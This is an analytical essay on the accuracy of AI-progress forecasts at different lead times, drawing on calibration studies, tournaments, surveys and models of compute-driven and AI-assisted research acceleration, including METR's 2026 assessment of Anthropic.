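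niplav also tried to estimate the lead time at which forecasts become no better than chance, which is a limit of skill with random guessing as the baseline. For the pooled PredictionBook forecasts, a logistic curve put it at 18 years and an exponential curve at 75 days. For Metaculus the figures were 3.6 years and one day. Averages within questions ranged from 4.4 years to far longer than the age of the universe. With answers this far apart, the data can't provide a general limit that AI forecasters could borrow.

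### Wrong direction or too much confidence

Forecasters can be wrong in two ways that need different corrections. They should raise their forecasts if outcomes are usually higher than they expected, and widen their ranges if outcomes too often fall above or below them.

Checking where each outcome fell in the forecaster's probability distribution can distinguish guesses that were too low from overconfidence. If the forecaster is well calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. If the outcomes bunch near the top, the forecaster guessed too low, and if they bunch at both ends, the forecaster was overconfident.

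Open Philanthropy (2023) applied this test to questions about AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with lead times from six months to over six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Outcomes for these 69 were spread evenly through the forecast distributions, with no sign of a general bias, but forecasters had erred in opposite directions on different topics. They had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that difference.

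Some of the overestimates may have little to do with AI. One measure of computing power came from a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also ended before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The forecasts were also overconfident, at least when they were too high. In those cases, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, it would fall between them four times as often as below the 10th. Overall, about 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. On a scale where the even spread scores zero, the forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus.

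Open Philanthropy found no effect of lead time on accuracy, even after controlling for the type of question. This is only weak evidence that lead time doesn't matter, because the analysis could include only questions that had already resolved, and so it mainly compared lead times of under a year with lead times of about two years. It also compared different questions, so it has the same problem as niplav's comparison.

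### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence at lead times of two to three years comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

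Four of the results concerned AI. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth was a gold-medal performance by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities of what actually happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

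| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But faster progress in language models would raise all four probabilities, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four. The results are strong evidence that they guessed too low, but much weaker evidence about whether their probabilities are generally too extreme.

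The same people who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were more than 30 times too high. Assuming from the AI results that forecasters always underestimate technology would have made the climate forecasts worse.

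Across all the questions, individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules, so the result doesn't show that the trend rule would also have beaten people on the AI questions.

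Superforecasters and experts had nearly the same overall accuracy, though the experts did better on the four AI outcomes. The tournament also asked about risks up to 2100, and participants' accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with their views on those risks. At least so far, a good short-term record doesn't help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe.

### Forecasts for 2025

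In a survey around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of all 421 participants. The last column of the table shows the skill of the median forecast, measured by comparing its absolute errors with those of a baseline that assumes no change. The starting scores are the best results after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

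| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

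The median forecast beat this easy baseline on all five. It had little skill on SWE-bench Verified because there was less progress left to predict and forecasters overestimated it. On Cybench, some participants thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny, so they were trying to predict what companies would report as well as what models could do.

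Participants did less well on consequences outside the benchmarks. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge their skill with much confidence.

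The largest error was in the forecast of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The survey gave participants a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct baseline for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct baseline would have given $19.2 billion. The outdated baseline therefore explains part of the error, but most of it came from underestimating growth. Participants overestimated public concern about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

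These forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately than those in the 2022 tournament, but this may be due more to who took part than to the shorter lead time. Most of them found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. People who expect fast progress will look accurate in a year of fast progress, whatever the lead time. Within the survey, however, participants who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

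The median also doesn't reflect the boldest forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* grades what individual people said in public. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the review rates mostly false. The AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics, that year, and none did. Collections like this can show that some people were wildly optimistic, but not how common this was, since someone had to pick which statements to include.

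### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but within seven weeks of making her forecast for 2026, she thought it was too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which was still below her 20th percentile of 15 hours and her median of 24. However, much of the growth she expected for the year had already happened. Going from Opus 4.5's five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and almost 1.3 of them had happened by the time Opus 4.6 came out, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

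Her forecast may have been overconfident as well as too low. If her distribution was close to normal on a logarithmic scale, a range from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 at the 80th implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings. She would then have given only about a 1% chance to a time horizon above 100 hours, the level she expected by March. This suggests that her range was too narrow for a year in which the growth rate might change, though a single result can't establish poor calibration.

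*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. Participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR's chart already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, with more than seven months of the year left. That exceeded the public's median forecast, and the increase from 1.5 hours was about 89% of the increase the experts expected, measured in doublings.

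The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is close to what the slowest of METR's trends would give. If 80% time horizons grow as fast as 50% ones, a doubling time of 196 days turns 1.5 hours into about 3.5 by the end of December, and a doubling time of 131 days gives about 5.5. The panel also predicted when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, about as many as the experts expected in the remaining eight months of 2026. Their two medians therefore imply a sharp slowdown after 2026, though medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent.

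### AI 2027 ran ahead of events

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast by 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If progress continued at that rate, a milestone two years into the scenario would take just over three years. But the scenario predicts that progress will accelerate, so the pace in its first months is weak evidence about whether the later part will happen.

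Part of the error came from AI 2027's starting estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, which AI Futures Project later concluded was too high. Relevant evidence from a METR study of software developers came out only after publication. The group later estimated that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for early 2025. An error like this can make a forecast months early even if its growth rate is right.

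A detailed scenario is a different kind of forecast from a median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely. The timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, so he thought there was about an even chance that events would move more slowly. Slower progress by itself therefore isn't evidence that he was overconfident. The group also graded its own work, using some judgement about how to combine the measures.

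AI 2027 overestimated progress in the same year that the AI Digest participants underestimated it on Cybench and OSWorld. The errors differed partly because the participants were predicting benchmark scores, which depend on what a model can do in a test, while AI 2027 also relied on estimates of how useful AI was to researchers.

### Language models as forecasters

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) combines the results of Metaculus's quarterly contests with other studies and concludes that automated forecasters are better than the public but still worse than the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes claims that language models have caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But it points out that Metaculus's contests include only short-term questions, so they can't show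 how well language models forecast further ahead.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on scientific results published after the models' training data ended. Given four possible methods, GPT-5.4 chose the right one 79% of the time. But when asked whether a given advance would happen at all, every model was right close to 50% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time.

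The models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months depending on the model. This is partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the events. They included only advances that had happened by March 2026, which left out any that a model expected by then but that had not happened. A well-calibrated forecaster's dates would also seem too late on average in such a test.

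### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested how lead time affects forecasts by language models of different strengths. They used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build rival empires. They had computer players play many games, stopped each game partway through and gave language models a written report on its world. The models then forecast six quantities, such as an empire's treasury, population and number of technologies, at seven lead times. Since the worlds were new, no model could have seen the outcomes in training.

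Each model gave five percentiles for every quantity, from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to forecasts of numbers:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the result is at most z, y is the actual result, and the term in square brackets is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the squared error over every possible threshold z, so lower scores are better, and a very distant upper percentile can add a lot to the score.

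They then ranked 28 models by ECI score and by forecast accuracy. More capable models generally forecast better at the shortest lead time, where the correlation between the two rankings was +0.67, but worse at the longest, where it was −0.42.

The main reason was the 90th percentile, which more capable models set higher because they detected rapid growth and left room for more. This improved their forecasts when growth continued but made the 90th percentile much too high when the trend broke. The penalty for a 90th percentile q is 0.9(y − q) if the result y is above q, and 0.1(q − y) if it is below.

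Suppose one model sets its 90th percentile at 2,000 and a more capable one sets it at 50,000. If growth continues and the result is 40,000, the first model's loss is 34,200 and the second's is 1,000. If growth breaks and the result is 500, the first model's loss is 150 and the second's is 4,950. The second model has the lower average loss only if growth continues more than about 13% of the time.

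To check that explosive growth was needed, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure cut transmission. The models were given only the rising part. More capable models again forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.62. They did not forecast worse on a control series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, so the drop alone didn't cause the problem. The main results give a correlation of +0.61 for the control, though an appendix describes it as null.

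Real data gave similar results. Merrill and colleagues used weekly measles cases in American states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, and kept every season with adequate data, however severe. The correlation fell from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. It was also negative for COVID-19, hyperinflation and house prices before the 2008 crash, but they had selected those cases because the trend broke. They found no such reversal for influenza, which rose less steeply.

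Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. It reversed the result for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

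#### How much this applies to AI progress

The results depend heavily on how forecasts are scored. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same forecasts into yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a treasury would exceed a certain size, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.50. A yes-or-no score treats a forecast slightly above the threshold much the same as one a thousand times above it. Most tests of language models as forecasters use such scores, so they would miss this problem.

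The more capable models gave wider ranges, however, so they were not simply overconfident. In the game, at the longest lead time, results for the quantities that could fall were below the models' 90th percentiles only 61% of the time on average, instead of 90%. More capable models came closer to 90%, but this better calibration at the top of the range came with enormous errors in the cases where growth broke. CRPS in ordinary units gives those errors a lot of weight. If errors in forecasts of AI time horizons were measured in doublings, an overestimate by a factor of 1,000 would count as only ten times as bad as one by a factor of two, so the ranking of models might change.

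The evidence from the game is also less certain than the epidemic result. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02. For the four quantities that could fall, the correlation was −0.50, but without the treasury it was −0.26, which could easily be chance. The treasury was an extreme case, falling by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the worlds. A rank correlation doesn't show how much worse the forecasts became. The most capable model tested was Opus 4.6.

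AI capability can grow more slowly, but it is unlikely to collapse as a treasury or an epidemic can. Of the six quantities, the most similar to AI capability is probably the number of technologies an empire has discovered, which could never fall in these games. More capable models still forecast that number slightly better at the longest lead time, with a correlation of +0.22, although this too could be chance.

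## Forecasts when the causes of progress change

A measles epidemic slows down largely because fewer people are left to infect. A forecaster who knows this can predict the slowdown while cases are still rising, which isn't possible by only extending the curve. AI forecasters can try the same approach by modelling the causes of progress. If they expect one cause to weaken, they can use the model to estimate how much progress will slow.

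A trend in calendar time can't separate the effects of compute and algorithms, because both improved over the same years. Suppose effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, has grown twelvefold a year. Compute may have grown twofold and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, or the other way round. If companies stopped adding compute and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow sixfold a year in the first case and twofold in the second.

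Algorithms might not keep improving as before, because researchers find better ones by running experiments, which also use compute. A causal model has to assume how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, and a wrong assumption can make its forecasts worse than those from simply extrapolating a trend.

### A model driven by compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a general equation for the time horizon:

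Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. It follows that

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. They estimate that ε is about 0.454, so multiplying effective compute by 10 multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8.

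They take their equation for algorithms from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that a company spends on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments speed up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If algorithms improve too fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles at

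growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

While compute grows as fast as it has recently, half of any departure from this rate disappears within months. If experiments and training each keep a fixed share of the company's research compute, the equations combine into

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth of research compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

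This result is more pessimistic than Ho and colleagues' estimate that capability would still grow at about 55% of its current rate if companies stopped raising training compute. Whitfill and colleagues' model gives a similar figure, about 49%, if only training compute stops growing and λ/β is 0.95, a value they quote for OpenAI. But if experimental compute also stops growing, the rate of progress in their model eventually falls to zero.

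Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms has no term for researchers. They assume that only compute limits the pace of research, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would make no difference. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until such a feedback loop begins.

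An appendix adds human researchers to the model. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, halving the growth of compute would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45%, close to the 50% reduction in the model without researchers. This version doesn't cover the case where AI suddenly makes each researcher several times more productive.

### Evidence for the model

Whitfill and colleagues derive a constant ε from the fact that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If ε had been changing, constant growth in compute would not have produced constant growth in time horizons.

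They also tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained with much the same algorithms, so A stays fixed while C varies. If ε is constant, each family's time horizons should form a straight line when plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, and both lines should have the same slope. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

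A single slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation within the groups of results, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The lines flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest models with little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss. This raised the share of variation accounted for to 94.9%.

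A flattening curve fitted slightly better still, with an R² of 0.972. It implies that ε falls as compute grows, so each further doubling of the time horizon takes more compute than the last. The test also can't show how algorithms improve, because it holds them fixed. Whitfill and colleagues point out that other models with a constant ε would also pass the test.

The estimate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Subtracting compute's contribution from the growth of time horizons implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. Time-horizon data therefore can't determine how much of past progress came from algorithms.

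METR's revised estimates show faster growth since 2024, which also makes the assumption of constant growth harder to defend. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, only faster growth in compute could have caused such a speed-up.

### If compute slows down

To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that a dollar would buy more computing every year, as it had since 2018, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

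With the slowdown, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the plain trend. The delay for the 80% time horizon is longer, at seven years, because that milestone comes later on any path and more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown begins. For example, suppose time horizons double every seven months until 2028 and every fourteen months after that. A milestone one doubling away in 2028 arrives seven months late, and a milestone six doublings away arrives three and a half years late.

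With the curve that flattens, the delays are longer. A time horizon of one week arrives seven years late instead of two.

Compute in this projection hardly slows before 2028, so the model and the plain trend give almost the same forecasts for 2026 and 2027. The model becomes useful only at lead times long enough to include the slowdown, and those forecasts depend on whether OpenAI follows its spending plan. The trend has also moved. METR measured a time horizon of roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and from there even a doubling time of seven months would bring one-month tasks in the spring of 2028.

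### The weakening link to training compute

Forecasters often use the compute of a single training run as their predictor, because outsiders can estimate it. This predictor failed badly for GPT-5. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so a forecast from training compute alone would have put GPT-5 behind GPT-4.5. Instead, GPT-5 was ahead by about a year's normal progress on Ho and colleagues' capability scale.

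One reason the pace of progress can change is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 revision, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

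Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning. Increasing that amount tenfold raises its total training compute by only 9%. Another tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, which is still affordable, but a third would multiply it by 5.5. Reinforcement learning can therefore grow much faster than total training compute for a few years, and a forecaster who tracks only the total will miss most of the change. If this growth caused the recent speed-up, a forecaster who extends the speed-up will overestimate later progress.

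Companies also use compute when a model runs. A reasoning model can do better without further training if it gets more time to work on a problem. Whitfill and colleagues leave run-time compute out of their estimates, so a company that shifted compute from training to run time could improve its results while the compute they measure grew more slowly.

The GPT-5 example is less of a problem for their model than for forecasts based on single training runs, because their predictor includes the compute used for experiments. In part of their analysis, they assume that training takes only about a tenth of research compute. OpenAI could have used less compute to train GPT-5 and still used more for the research behind it. But outsiders know much less about the compute used for experiments, so this better predictor is harder to observe.

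### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI becomes an important driver of research, compute will be an incomplete predictor of progress, however carefully forecasters measure it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigates whether this has already happened.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the data it received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms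 over time, training compute in different areas, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR could therefore directly examine several drivers of progress that outsiders usually have to infer from results.

AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This uncertainty matters more at longer lead times. If the new pace lasted another two years, Anthropic's models would gain as much as they would have in 3 to 5.6 years at the old pace. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, so the speed-up could be much smaller than the main estimate.

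Much of the evidence comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that growth otherwise continued at its old rate. As thezvi points out, the public models alone are consistent with that explanation.

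METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. This finding is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model. In the model, if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the pace of progress doubles only if experimental compute grows about three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. In their data for OpenAI, compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as time horizons, so experimental compute would have to grow about 37-fold a year. Either some other driver has become important or Anthropic benefited from changes that the model leaves out.

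METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's contribution Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began, and that AI's share has grown since.

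The public evidence for AI's share is fairly weak. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is twice what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

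Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the effect from code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but he assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

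Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence from a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave outside forecasters without the information they need to build a causal model.

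Even people who have seen the redacted evidence can find it hard to interpret. METR says much of it had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them. METR's summary, which also appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions disagreement within the team. It also says such a large speed-up would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. METR staff reached their conclusion despite this reason for doubt, which counts somewhat in its favour.

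The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. His forecast now looks too low, although METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August also understated the speed-up at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

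### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the difference: the scores of Anthropic's early models may understate how good they were, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

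Catch-up growth could produce a similar gap. A company that starts behind its competitors can adopt methods they have already proven, so it improves faster than the industry until it catches up, then slows down. If this explains part of the 1.9, a forecast for Anthropic should assume slower growth after the catch-up ends, while a forecast for the best model from any company should use something closer to 1.4 from the start. Over two years, progress at 1.9 times the old rate equals 3.8 years of progress at the old rate, compared with 2.8 years at 1.4 times.

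More spending on other inputs could also have contributed. METR's statement about compute concerns training, but companies also spend on researchers, experiments and data. Whitfill and colleagues' appendix gives a way to check whether hiring alone could explain the speed-up. With their parameters for OpenAI, and compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the research workforce would have to grow about 30-fold a year to double the pace of progress, which is faster than any company hires. OpenAI's research workforce has recently grown 1.6-fold a year. Hiring, experiments and better data could together explain a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3 times more easily than one of 1.9 times, so the case for AI as the main cause depends on how large the speed-up is.

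The index may exaggerate progress, because it measures tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR also says its estimate may be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the practical effects of the models.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what METR's result implies for researchers. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

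Cotra starts from the fact that researchers improve algorithms, which are only part of progress. If algorithms supplied about half of past growth and compute continues as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't provide. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. To go two to three times as fast, Anthropic would need four to nine times as much effective labour. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, the boost to labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the boost today is about tenfold.

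Cotra's estimate is close to the 12 that employees report, but that agreement deserves little weight because the polls are such poor evidence. As a separate check, Whitfill and colleagues' parameters imply that if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, AI assistance would have to multiply research labour about 19-fold over a year for the new pace to last. The required multiple is 11 if compute grows 2.5-fold a year and 28 if it grows fourfold. Cotra's estimate is at the low end of what these parameters imply, but in the same general range.

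Cotra then considers what happens if the process compounds, with better models helping researchers build the next ones even sooner. She writes that the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, and calls it naive because it assumes that the recent acceleration continues to build. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in its current view.

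### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Progress that has doubled its pace may not keep accelerating, because AI assistance could raise growth to a new rate and hold it there. In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on this question. The version of Whitfill and colleagues' 2025 model that includes labour allows a rough calculation.

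With their parameters for OpenAI, when research labour grows 1% faster, effective compute eventually grows about 0.64% faster. Now suppose that AI assistance makes labour grow along with effective compute, and let φ be the strength of this effect. If φ is 1, each doubling of effective compute also doubles the amount of research labour. Let P be the long-run pace of progress relative to a world without AI assistance. That pace is 1 from the ordinary causes, plus whatever the feedback adds:

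P = 1 + 0.64 × φ × P

Solving for P gives

P = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.64φ)

If 0.64φ is below 1, each round of improvement produces a smaller one, and growth settles at a higher but constant rate. Once 0.64φ exceeds 1, the rounds get larger, and progress accelerates even if compute stops growing.

| Each doubling of effective compute multiplies research labour by | Long-run pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1 (no AI assistance) | the old pace |
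| 1.3 | 1.3 times the old pace |
| 1.7 | 2 times |
| 2.1 | 3 times |
| 3 or more | keeps accelerating |

METR's plausible range, 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, is compatible with feedback too weak to sustain itself. If growth has already settled at twice the old pace, the feedback is about half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

Growth may still be accelerating, however, because AI assistance has increased over the past year. The strength of the feedback can also change. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research as an assistant, but METR saw signs that models will soon contribute more on their own. A system that can do a whole project without waiting for a person could increase research labour much more than an assistant of similar ability.

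However, the model assumes that labour can always partly substitute for experiments. If researchers with ten times the output spend most of their time waiting for experiments, additional labour adds less and less, and the threshold becomes harder to reach. The parameters are also rough estimates for one company. Because the strength of the feedback is so uncertain, a forecaster can't rule out either steady growth or continuing acceleration.

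### Diverging paths

An illustrative calculation shows how soon these possibilities matter for a forecast. Start with a time horizon of 16 hours that is currently doubling every six months, or twice a year. On one path, compute growth slows and takes the growth rate of the time horizon down with it, by half every year. On another, AI assistance compounds and the growth rate doubles every year. The number of doublings after T years is

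slowing compute: 2 × (1 − 2^(−T)) ÷ ln 2

constant growth: 2 × T

compounding assistance: 2 × (2^T − 1) ÷ ln 2

| Lead time | Slowing compute | Constant growth | Compounding assistance | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29 hours | 32 hours | 37 hours | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 43 hours | 64 hours | 118 hours | 2.7 |
| 24 months | 72 hours | 256 hours | about 6,500 hours | 90 |

All three paths have the same time horizon and the same growth rate on the day of the forecast. After six months they are still too close together for METR's measurements to distinguish. Even the gap at 12 months is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. A forecaster who is wrong about the causes may therefore make good forecasts for most of a year before much larger errors appear.

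The forecasts also differ in when the time horizon reaches one month of work (167 hours). It takes about 13 months with compounding assistance and 20 months with constant growth. With slowing compute, the horizon levels off at 118 hours, so it never reaches 167.

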